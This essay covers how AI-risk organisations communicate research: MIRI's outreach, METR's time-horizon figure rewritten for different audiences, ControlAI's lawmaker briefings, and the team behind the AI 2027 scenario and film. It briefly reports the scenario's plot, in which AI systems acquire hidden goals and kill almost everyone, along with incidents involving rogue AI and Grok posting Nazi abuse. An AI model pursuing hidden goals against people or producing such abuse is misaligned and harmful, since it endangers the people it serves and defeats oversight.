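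*MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* reports that the authors' interviews and other appearances had received millions of views by December. They had spoken to people including the political interviewer Ezra Klein, the science communicator Hank Green and the podcaster Sam Harris. Some reviewers called the book essential, while others dismissed it. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

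MIRI also claims some influence on politicians. Members of Congress told its staff that the book had affected their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026, according to the first-anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). But politicians are often kind to authors they meet, and MIRI itself thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

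It is unclear how much of this was due to the mixed team. *MIRI Comms is hiring* reports that the 2025 communications team was organised around making the launch go well and helped the authors assemble the online supplement. The team surely helped the authors give more interviews and prepare for them better. But both authors come from the research side, and Yudkowsky was in demand before MIRI had much of a communications team. In 2023, the media wanted more interviews than MIRI could give, though Bensinger was the only person on communications for most of the year. In 2024, the team grew to five and demand fell somewhat. Public interest in AI evidently rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with the size of MIRI's communications team.

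By December 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI's middle estimate of its 2026 spending was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach. It planned to produce less new material and spend more time helping others use what it already had. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments were working. The hiring post describes an imaginary meeting that includes a report on half a dozen metaphors that MIRI and another organisation have tested on one common confusion. In this example, the spokespeople then receive the metaphor that people understand best.

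AI StopWatch, the daily news channel that MIRI announced in June 2026, covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. The team hopes that people who come for the news will become more willing to consider MIRI's view of the long-term danger. MIRI could check this audience model by seeing how many regular readers of the news items go on to read about extinction. Cooperation with the governance team has also continued, and MIRI has published summaries for general readers of two of that team's papers, including a sample treaty for halting AI development. The book is now available in seven other languages.

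### Blunt or diplomatic?

MIRI's style has been as contentious as its models of its audience. When Duleba became communications manager, several people told her that MIRI should be more diplomatic. They said it should stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss, and avoid losing credibility by sounding strange.

There are good reasons for this advice. Policymakers work by compromise, as Duleba acknowledges, and an official who might have supported compulsory safety tests may stop talking to someone who wants to shut the industry down. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the moderates' belief that caution maintains good relations with universities, companies and governments. If officials lump all the groups in the field together, one group's bluntness can also reduce goodwill towards the others.

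Duleba gave MIRI's reasons for ignoring the advice. Many organisations already take the moderate line, she wrote, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, so speaking candidly adds something missing. She also wrote that audiences are tired of political speech and can tell when somebody is manipulating them. Above all, MIRI is asking for something so drastic that she thought only the full message could move people to do it. She accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term.

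The two sides are partly arguing about different things, namely what to ask for and how to sound when asking. If MIRI really believes that nothing short of a halt will save us, asking for less would be misleading, so its concern for honesty determines what it should ask for but not its tone. A group could propose a worldwide halt in the dry language of a treaty lawyer, which is roughly what the governance team did with its sample treaty.

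Alexander also noticed that each side thinks the message it honestly believes is also the better publicity. Such a coincidence is unusual, so both sides have reason to want to test which message works better.

The book is weak evidence that bluntness does less damage than advocates of a more diplomatic tone feared. A retired three-star general, former directors of the White House National Security Council and the economist Ben Bernanke all endorsed it despite its blunt title. But publishers print only the endorsements they get, and outsiders don't know how many people declined. We also don't know how a gentler book by the same authors would have done.

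Events have since brought parts of the industry closer to MIRI's position. In autumn 2026, MIRI noted that the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. It also mentioned a prominent resignation from the AI company Anthropic and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. The resignation and the incidents may well have changed more minds than any book.

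Bluntness can also draw attention to the wrong thing. In October 2026 Soares told an interviewer that he doesn't save for retirement and puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026) led with the savings, though it later said that the probability was his personal estimate and that he does not consider extinction inevitable. Someone who saw only the headline would learn about his retirement savings and his fear of extinction, but not why he thinks AI could cause it.

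### What studies of scientific teams add

MIRI is one organisation with unusual views, so other mixed teams may not have had similar trouble. The best studies of mixed teams concern scientists from different disciplines who work together. These studies are only a rough guide to teams that combine research with art or journalism. A physicist and a biologist have different methods and vocabularies but both want to publish research, whereas a researcher and a film-maker may not even agree on what counts as a good result.

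Cummings and Kiesler (2005), in *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries*, studied 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation funded in 1998 and 1999 to encourage work across fields. They asked the researchers how they had coordinated their work and what the results were. Researchers on projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those on projects with fewer. Projects spread over more universities were less well coordinated, and their researchers reported fewer good outcomes, though meeting in person reduced the problem somewhat.

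The participants were judging their own projects, and those involving many universities may have been harder to begin with. Still, the result suggests that distance causes some of the problems people tend to blame on differences between professions. MIRI lets its communications staff work remotely, in Berkeley, or both. If a writer in another city waits two days for every answer from a researcher, they may decide that scientists and writers can't work together, when a weekly call would have solved the problem. This makes the August retreat look more worthwhile, even if it left some disputes open.

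Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied almost 900 scientists based at research centres and their 32,000 articles, and measured how far apart the disciplines combined in each scientist's work were. More interdisciplinary work received more citations, but the scientists who did it published fewer papers. Leahey and colleagues suggest that combining fields takes more thought and coordination, or that such papers are harder to get past reviewers.

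MIRI's years look rather similar, with very little output in 2024 and a prominent book in 2025. This is weak evidence, because books take a long time whoever writes them, and citations measure attention from other scientists, not from the public. But the study gives a reason not to judge a mixed team by how much it publishes. Suppose that researchers alone would publish ten articles a year with 20,000 readers each, while a mixed team would publish six with 50,000 readers each. The mixed team would publish 40% less but reach 300,000 readers instead of 200,000 (counting anyone who reads two articles twice). If its articles drew only 30,000 readers each, it would reach 180,000, fewer than the researchers alone.

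The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2025) reviewed research of this kind in *The Science and Practice of Team Science*. Their advice includes agreeing early on goals, roles and ways of handling conflict, for instance in a written charter. The Academies did not test charters in existential risk centres, but the advice fits what happened at MIRI, where people discovered how differently they pictured their readers only after they had begun writing.

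### Signs of trouble

A manager can often spot this kind of problem before the launch date. One sign is a draft that comes back with comments such as "nobody will follow this" and "everyone will object to that", when no one has shown it to an outsider. Another is a piece that the team keeps restarting. Drafts normally change less with each revision, so repeated restarts usually mean that people haven't agreed on whom the piece is for. More editing is then a waste of time, and the manager should get the team to name one kind of reader and test the piece on three or four of them.

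How early people join a project also matters. If writers only ever receive finished papers, they can shorten the sentences but can't do much about the argument. If researchers first see a script the day before filming, they can only correct a mistake by delaying the shoot, and the film crew will soon see them as obstructive.

Communication work also slows down when it has to wait for a few senior people. In 2024 MIRI wanted another spokesperson because it was short of Yudkowsky's time and energy. When five drafts are waiting for the same senior researcher, hiring a sixth writer will only make the queue longer.

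### Who should have the last word

Teams can avoid many of these disputes by agreeing in advance who decides what. The table gives one reasonable division based on the cases above, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

| Question | Who decides | Limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the piece for, and what should it ask them to do? | The centre's leaders, before drafting begins | They reopen it only if circumstances change |
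| Is the claim true, and how certain should it sound? | A researcher who knows the work | Must explain the error and accept any wording that fixes it |
| What order, examples, length and tone suit the reader? | The writer or director | May not change what the claim means |
| Which version do readers understand better? | Readers, in a quick trial | The trial must use the intended audience |
| Is it ready? | The manager | May not overrule an unanswered objection about fact |

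A centre also needs to make clear when somebody is speaking for it. Howe's post about his new job was an early attempt by MIRI to let staff write in their own voices, so that they could try more approaches and take individual responsibility for their mistakes. By contrast, in autumn 2026 MIRI published a piece by the governance researcher Aaron Scher that Soares, Yudkowsky and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, endorsed on MIRI's behalf. When this distinction is clear, senior staff can review official statements most closely and let personal posts go out faster.

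Titles are the hardest case, because they belong to both the second and the third rows of the table. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding, but its title leaves out that last condition. MIRI hopes that humanity will one day build smarter-than-human AI, once people know how to do it safely, and someone who had seen only the cover would not guess this. But few people would pick up a book with the whole condition in its title. Here the authors were the researchers, so they could make the trade-off themselves. In a team where one person knows the subject and another writes the title, the researcher might reasonably agree to leave the condition off the cover as long as it appears on the first page.

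Researchers and writers will sometimes disagree about whether an objection concerns fact or style, since a researcher who dislikes a breezy sentence can easily persuade himself that it is inaccurate. A manager can ask the researcher to write down the false belief that an ordinary reader would take away from the sentence. The writer has to change the sentence only if the researcher can name one.

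## Adapting one finding for different audiences

A team that has agreed on what a finding means still has to explain it to people who want it for different purposes. A member of parliament may have a few minutes to decide whether to raise it with a minister. A journalist needs a figure that will hold up when an expert challenges it, and someone watching a video at home may only want to know whether to worry. If the team writes the press version from the paper, the briefing from the press version and the video from the briefing, each writer will cut a little more and nobody will notice how much is missing. Writing every version from the same full statement of the finding is safer.

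A centre can do this in five steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with its conditions and uncertainty. The researchers should do this before anyone thinks about style.
2. Name the audience and the decision it faces. "The public" is too broad. "People who have tried a chatbot and weren't impressed" is more useful.
3. Decide which qualifications must survive. A qualification has to stay if leaving it out would give this audience a false belief that could affect its decision.
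4. Choose the form, such as a one-page note, a conversation, a chart or a game.
5. Test the draft on members of that audience by asking them to explain the finding back.

The third step is likely to cause the most argument, because researchers and writers often picture different readers, as they did at MIRI.

### One finding in full

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. METR publishes results for newer models on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

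To get these results, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, and times them. It has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

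The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes a person twice as long, which is a simple case of the kind of curve METR fits. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, its odds of success are even on a 16-hour task, two to one on an 8-hour task and four to one on a 4-hour task. Four to one is an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is only 4 hours.

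In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In early September this was still the newest entry in the page's update log.

The result is given as "at least 16" hours, even though its interval extends down to 8.5, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR has since enlarged the collection, but it evidently has trouble finding tasks long enough for the newest models. "At least" means that the test was near the limit of what it could measure, while the interval shows the estimate's statistical uncertainty, so 16 hours is not a guaranteed minimum.

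The full statement might read:

> In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours). The estimate is based on more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and is near the limit of what those tasks can measure.

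This would be a dreadful sentence to read aloud, but only the team has to use it.

### What happens to the 50% and the hours

The policy version comes from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote for governments with guidance from over 100 experts. They report that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a human programmer about half an hour. But the report's press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to tasks of multiple hours.

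Both may be right. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With the simple curve above, its 80% horizon would be a quarter of that, or 34 minutes. So the report's list probably uses a stricter success rate than the press release, though it doesn't state the rate. Without that rate, a legislator who read "half an hour" in February and "at least 16 hours" in May might conclude that AI had improved 32-fold in three months. Newer models account for some of that difference, but much of it could come from the change in success rate.

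Popular accounts often define the measure correctly and then describe it more loosely. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg labels his chart with the 50% success rate and warns that it doesn't cover every real job. He then says the chart shows how much software work AI can "complete reliably", even though a 50% success rate means failing half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* refers to the longest task a model can complete, but mentions the probability of success in its account of the method.

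The term "hours" is even easier to misunderstand. The *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a website that uses METR's data, has the heading "How long can AI actually work on its own?" METR corrects this misunderstanding on its own page, where it explains that the hours describe how difficult a task is for people. An AI agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

A simplified explanation can avoid these errors. A blog review for engineers, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains the idea with one example, a Python program that takes a specialist about eight hours to speed up. In one short paragraph, the reviewer gives the success rate, says whose time the hours measure and admits to simplifying.

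The table compares the wording with which five of these versions introduce the measure.

| Version | Success rate | Uncertainty | What "hours" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR's abstract) | 50% | Approximate figure, no interval | Time people typically take |
| METR's results page | 50% or 80% | Interval, plus a warning above 16 hours | Time a human expert takes |
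| Bengio and colleagues | "Reliably", with no number | Approximate figure, no interval | Time a human programmer takes |
| Poleg | 50%, then "reliably" | No interval | Length of the task |
| Engineers' blog review | 50% | Says that both numbers are estimates | Time a human expert takes |

Writers adapting a finding usually cut the interval first. This did less harm when METR was measuring horizons of an hour or two, which fell in the middle of its range of tasks. For Mythos Preview, the top of the interval is more than six times the bottom, so a version that gives only "16 hours" makes the result look far more precise than it is.

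### Three short versions

A legislator might use the Mythos figure to decide whether the government should check such systems. She needs to know roughly how capable the model is, how sure METR is and what kind of work it tested. She doesn't need the term "time horizon", and working days will mean more to her than hours.

> METR, a research group, compares AI systems with skilled people on software tasks. In May 2026 it estimated that a leading system would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days. The true figure could be between one and seven working days, because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. These were well-defined technical tasks, so the result doesn't mean that AI can replace a whole job. One question for the minister is who in government tests these systems.

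The last sentence is a suggestion, not part of METR's finding. An organisation that wants the legislator to support a particular law should say so separately.

Journalists have to decide whether to run the story and what to put in the headline. They need the exact figures and a warning about the most tempting mistake.

> METR estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours). This means METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on technical tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, not that it can work unattended for 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a poor basis for ranking the best models.

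The sub-editor who writes the headline may read only the first line of this, so the centre could also suggest a headline, such as "AI completes about half of two-day software tasks in tests".

A general viewer probably has no immediate decision to make beyond whether to keep watching and whether to take the subject seriously.

> In tests in spring 2026, one of the best AI models had roughly a fifty-fifty chance of completing a programming job that would take a skilled person two days. The testers aren't certain about the two days. It could be one day, or more than a week even with work on evenings and weekends. The test jobs were also tidy and had clear right answers, unlike most of our work.

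This draft contains a mistake that is easy to make in lively writing. Fifty-five hours is about seven working days, but "evenings and weekends on top" makes it sound longer. A researcher who compared the draft with the full statement would catch this, and the writer could change the sentence to "It could be nearer one, or as many as seven." The correction omits the exact interval but still shows how wide it is.

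All three versions leave out how much a second attempt is likely to help, which a manager deciding whether to let an AI agent keep trying needs to know and a legislator probably doesn't. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt at every task would raise its overall success from 50% to about 58%. If every attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise it to 75%.

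The team could test the drafts by asking five people from each audience what the AI did for 16 hours, or for two days. Anyone who answers that it was working has misread the sentence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) recommends trying material on different target groups and keeping its creators out of the feedback rounds. This is sensible because a writer in the room will be tempted to help people towards the right answer.

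### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published an unusually detailed account of talking to politicians, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She estimates that 80–85% of the UK parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none.

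Her briefings lasted about 45 minutes. She advises explaining any idea the listener might not know and replacing technical terms with plain descriptions. Lawmakers also need points they can repeat, because they will have to defend any public position they take to constituents and colleagues. They can repeat "half of two-day software tasks" much more easily than "a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours".

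García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting. She also advises giving every party the same message and being open about how certain each claim is. Whether a lawmaker had a background in computing or a child working in technology affected the conversation more than their party did.

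Finding out what a lawmaker already worries about can help. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where one member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. METR's figure is somewhat relevant to the first concern, since an agent that can do long technical tasks may need wide access to an office's systems. It has very little to do with the second, and a briefer would be misleading lawmakers by suggesting otherwise.

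ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction risk and regulation, and by May 2025 one in three of those it met had signed. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports 125 signatories a year later and a conversion rate of about 48.5% over more than 160 meetings. If a third of the first 70 signed and 48.5% of 160 signed overall, then very roughly 60% of the other 90 did.

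Better explanations may have caused some of this rise, but there are other possible causes. García Martínez writes that support spread more easily after the first 40 or 50 signatures, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Scandals over deepfakes also made AI harder to ignore. The assessment isn't independent, because its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Signing also doesn't show that someone understood the argument, and nobody appears to have tested whether the signatories could explain it a month later.

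Her experience also complicates the advice to test drafts. Staffers and MPs told ControlAI at first that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, and García Martínez now wants much more evidence before she changes a central message than before she changes a detail. Her rule makes sense when readers are predicting what other people will accept. But if two of five staffers think that METR's model ran for 16 hours, the team should fix the sentence right away, because those two are reporting their own confusion.

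Even a careful campaign can shorten a claim so much that it misleads. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 US members of Congress and staff", which a quick reader may take to mean a hundred members of Congress. lgonza breaks the figure down into 18 members, plus staff at more than 90 congressional offices.

### Reports in layers

A report can serve several audiences if readers can choose how much detail to read. The report by Bengio and colleagues opens with a one-page list of developments, followed by a three-page executive summary and a main text of about 130 pages. A minister with little time can read just the list, and an adviser who doubts one of its claims can look for the evidence in the relevant chapter.

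The weakness of this design is that many people will read only the top layer. García Martínez's description of parliamentary offices suggests that hardly anyone there has time for the rest. So each layer has to be accurate by itself, because many people who read a misleading sentence on page 10 will never see the footnote on page 30 that corrects it. Adding the success rate to the half-hour figure would have taken only a few words.

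Bengio and colleagues handle another qualification well. They say in both the list and the executive summary that AI performance is "jagged", meaning that systems can do some very hard tasks and fail at apparently simple ones. A reader who stops after the first page will still have seen this point.

The report makes no policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for experts nominated by over 30 countries and organisations to work on the same document, and it lets politicians who disagree about regulation use the same evidence. It also means that the parliamentarian who asked what she could do would need another source for an answer.

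A chart sometimes works better than text. Barrett and colleagues suggest one for executives and regulators who must decide whether a company may release an AI system and who often lack technical training. The chart separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence, with a few words of explanation. For METR's result, it would show that the method is well documented but that confidence in any exact number above 16 hours is low, a difference that a single rating of "medium" would hide.

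More information can also make an explanation worse. *Science Communications for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hudson and Franklin, 2023) describes research on a technique that explains an AI model's decision by calculating how much each variable contributed. The numbers overwhelmed ordinary users, who found a written list of the factors easier to understand and trusted it more. But trust is a doubtful measure of success, since people can also trust an explanation that leaves out something important.

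### Letting officials play it out

Some officials may learn more from making a decision than from reading about one. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that Cambridge researchers helped develop and that Lara Mani planned to evaluate, players take the roles of governments and AI companies as the technology advances.

METR's result would fit such a game well. Suppose a facilitator tells a team playing the health ministry that an AI agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The team can let the agent rebuild part of a hospital booking system, a job that would take a skilled programmer two days. If the team accepts, someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the bookings are lost and the team spends the next round dealing with angry hospital staff. After that, the players are unlikely to think a 50% horizon means the agent is reliable on tasks of that length.

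The coin would still overstate an agent's chances, because a hospital system is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, and METR has found that agents do worse on messy ones. The facilitator could lower the odds and explain why, which would also teach the players about the limits of the test.

In a game that explains a research finding, the designers choose what happens when an AI system fails, and players may remember an invented disaster as though an expert had forecast it. At the end, the facilitator should say which rules came from evidence and which the designers made up to keep the game moving.

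### The same steps with a volcano

The same procedure applies outside AI. Suppose volcanologists estimate that a volcano has a 10% chance of a large explosive eruption in the next 30 days, and that hot ash flows would probably reach two valleys on its western side. An emergency manager has to decide whether to evacuate the valleys, an airline whether to change its routes, and a farmer on the eastern side whether to move her cattle.

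The farmer, the airline and the emergency manager all need to know that the 10% chance covers the next 30 days, because the same chance spread over a century would call for very different plans. The farmer also needs a map, or she may flee a danger that is mostly on the other side of the mountain. The airline needs to know how high the ash might rise and which way the wind is blowing. The emergency manager will probably want to know why the scientists chose 10% and what would make them raise it.

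A siren can signal an evacuation but not the probability of an eruption, so residents have to learn what it means beforehand. If officials evacuate the valleys every time the chance of an eruption reaches 10%, and the estimates are accurate, about nine evacuations in ten will end without one. Residents who know this in advance are less likely to see a quiet month as proof that the scientists were wrong. In a crisis as long as the 2020–21 eruption on St Vincent, they will also compare each week's message with the last one.

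### When emphasis steers judgement

The same risk can be described as a 10% chance that a volcano will erupt or a 90% chance that it won't. Barrett and colleagues advise communicators to state the chance of harm when they describe risks from AI, because stating the chance of safety can make people take more risks. In their example, patients are more likely to accept a drug if they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than if they hear that 10% do.

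Hudson and Franklin take a stricter view. They accept that communicators have to choose a storyline, or frame, to make a complicated subject relevant to people's lives, but say it should help people engage with the subject without biasing their conclusions. On this view, it would be wrong to choose "10% will" over "90% won't" in order to get the decision it tends to produce.

Barrett and colleagues' advice makes most sense when too much caution does little harm. If a company delays an AI model for a month because a warning sounded alarming, it loses some money. But a patient who refuses a drug she needs may die, and a farmer who evacuates needlessly can lose her harvest. A communicator who always picks the alarming wording is making that trade-off for other people. Both wordings usually fit in one sentence, so there is seldom a good reason to leave one out. The legislator's version of METR's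 result therefore mentions both the half of the tasks that the model completes and the half that it fails.

Emphasis is more clearly helpful when it selects facts that affect the audience's decision. Telling the airline about ash and the farmer about valleys gives them different information without pushing either towards a conclusion. The communicator should still make the other facts available, because a farmer who plans to fly also needs to know about the ash.

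Researchers may find it hard to judge whether their wording is neutral. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 imagined developments in AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgements. A text that seems balanced to such an expert could therefore seem complacent to the public. Researchers at an existential risk centre may well have the opposite problem and write text that seems alarmist, since they chose to work on catastrophic risks.

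ControlAI's use of famous names is a harder case. García Martínez opens by showing lawmakers a 2023 statement signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, because she thinks lawmakers have little reason to believe her own claim that AI could cause extinction. Expert opinion is evidence for someone who can't check the technical arguments. But a lawmaker impressed by Bill Gates's name is responding partly to fame, and the list doesn't show how likely the signatories think extinction is.

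The campaign's own statement also shortens the original. The 2023 text called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's version stops at "global priority". It isn't obvious how the cut affects readers, because the comparison with nuclear war makes AI sound more frightening but also presents it as one danger among several. Someone dividing a limited budget among these risks would want to see the missing words.

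Communicators can check a choice of emphasis by asking whether they would be willing to explain it to the audience. They could easily tell an MP, "I'm starting with these signatures because you have no reason to take my word for it." Telling her "I left out the 90% because I thought you might relax" would be much more awkward.

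## Making a film or written scenario with a mixed team

A team that wants half an hour of someone's time, rather than the few minutes a briefing or press note takes, usually has to tell a story. The written scenario *AI 2027* and the film 80,000 Hours made from it are useful examples because both teams have described who did what, and the film-makers have also published their costs.

### Writing *AI 2027*

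The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows an American company whose AI systems take over its research and become far more capable than people within about a year. The systems also turn out to have their own goals. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China and the AI systems kill almost everybody in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and just manages to build systems that do what people want.

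In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, the forecaster Eli Lifland explains how the team divided the work. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had the overall vision for the project and supplied much of the plot. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. All three worked on all of the content, and Lifland later focused on forecasting when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would then improve. Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student, worked part time on computing power and security.

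Some forecasts shaped the story more than others. The team did much of the forecasting of computing power early and put the numbers straight into the plot, where it could adjust them without much rewriting. For the AI systems' goals, the forecasters listed several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance.

Dates were much harder to change, because a new date in a story can mean rewriting every scene that depends on it, while an ordinary report may need only a correction to one table. Before publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the key events slipped from 2027 to 2028, but moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team kept the original dates, partly because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the single most likely year.

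Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, joined the *AI 2027* project as a part-time volunteer in October 2024. The forecasters write in their notes on contributors that "the fun parts of the story are his". Lifland says that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and was probably a very large contributor to its success. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander claims no credit for the forecast or even for most of the writing and publicity. Both accounts could be true, because someone who writes a minority of the words can still determine whether people finish a document.

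But Alexander also brought his own readers. He announced the scenario on his popular blog and went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Kokotajlo, hoping his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. He compared himself to a Hollywood actor discussing a famine with an aid expert. According to his *AI Futures blogging and AMA*, he also wrote or co-wrote several of the project's later posts. His fame makes it harder to tell how much his rewriting of the drafts added to the scenario's reach.

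The project built the scenario's website with Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. A panel beside the text updates its figures as the reader scrolls. The detailed forecasts are in separate supplements, so readers who only want the story can skip the arguments about computing power, while sceptics can check them. Kokotajlo pasted half the scenario into a forum post but told people there to read it on the website.

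AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the best figures for the scenario's early readership. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the webpage and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. The visitor count includes people who left after the first paragraph of the 71-page scenario, so the number of actual readers must be lower.

Lifland put the attention at around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but he was less pleased with some of its effects. More people than he expected focused on the date in the title, which became more awkward when the forecasters later pushed their estimates back. He had also hoped others would write good scenarios in reply, but few did.

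By August 2026 the project had released another scenario, *AI 2040*. Lifland told AXRP that the next scenario, apparently this one, would show the US government acting as the team hoped it would. He said it would have more supporting research than *AI 2027* but a main text of roughly the same length.

### Turning the scenario into a film

The 80,000 Hours video team had little trouble choosing *AI 2027* for its first long film. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd needed something that strangers would watch on an unfamiliar channel. At the launch, they said they thought a film arguing that AI might be an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting them.

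A commenter had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions laid out. The two intuitions may apply to different stages, attracting an audience and persuading it. People will start a story by someone they don't know, but they have more reason to distrust a stranger who tells them what will happen in 2027 than one who sets out an argument they can check. A story could therefore help a new channel reach more people but make it harder to persuade them.

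According to Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, the film took about nine weeks to make, with three to four weeks of outlining and scripting, a three-day shoot, and about four and a half weeks of editing.

Scripting was the main bottleneck. A script needed sound research, a strong opening, a storyline and places for technical points. Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers commented on drafts. The team was still changing the words at the last minute, so it had to reshoot some scenes and record extra voiceover.

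The team could rent a studio and hire a camera operator, a lighting technician and a sound operator for three days, but it is much harder to hire someone for three days who understands AI forecasts and can keep a stranger watching for half an hour. Writing held up both films, as it had held up MIRI's website, so a second camera crew would not have got either film out sooner.

Floyd presented the film. His acting experience helped, but Messinger thinks his deep understanding of the subject and his own opinions about it were also valuable. A presenter who knows the subject this well can notice during filming when a smoother sentence has changed the meaning. An actor who had only learned the script would probably need a researcher on set to catch this.

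Phoebe Brooks managed the project and produced and edited the film. The team had intended to make something like the explainers of the news site Vox, but the film turned out much more cinematic. Messinger attributes this to Brooks's background in film and Floyd's in acting, and calls it "kind of a lucky accident". The cinematic style is perhaps the mixed team's clearest contribution, since a group of researchers would probably not have asked for it. Some viewers thought the film so polished that they guessed AI had generated Floyd.

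Editing took many rounds, and a typical round could attract more than 200 comments. One person might say a cut felt too fast, and another might suggest refilming a whole section. The editors kept separate versions for colleagues, graphics artists and outside reviewers.

Technical advisers approved the film shortly before release. By then the team could still correct a sentence with a new voiceover, but a mistake in the plot would have been very expensive to remove. The advisers' comments on the script were therefore probably more useful than their final approval.

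The team kept working after release, mostly on titles and thumbnails. It makes dozens of thumbnails for each film, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*. YouTube shows different versions to different people, and the results usually settle after about six hours. The team generally changes titles and thumbnails at different times so it can tell which change made the difference.

Small differences between thumbnails can matter a lot at this scale. If YouTube shows a film's thumbnail to a million people, one that 5% click on brings in 50,000 viewers, compared with 40,000 for one that 4% click on. YouTube will probably then recommend the film more widely if it has the better thumbnail.

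The team is not good at predicting which thumbnails will win. It made at least two of its three winning thumbnails after launch, and an earlier test with paid advertisements gave results that didn't match those on YouTube. Graphs did surprisingly well. The tests only measure clicks, so someone who knows the subject still has to reject misleading thumbnails before testing.

### Two films by the same team

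The team released its next long film in October 2025. Earlier that year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had started posting pro-Nazi abuse on Twitter and calling itself MechaHitler. In *The day Elon Musk’s AI became a Nazi*, Messinger and Floyd describe the film as a test of what they thought they had learned about production quality, storytelling and length. They expected it to do much worse than the *AI 2027* film. They also wanted to know whether they could write their own stories or depended on ones that experts and Alexander had already written.

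The table uses the team's figures from December 2025, except for the last row.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
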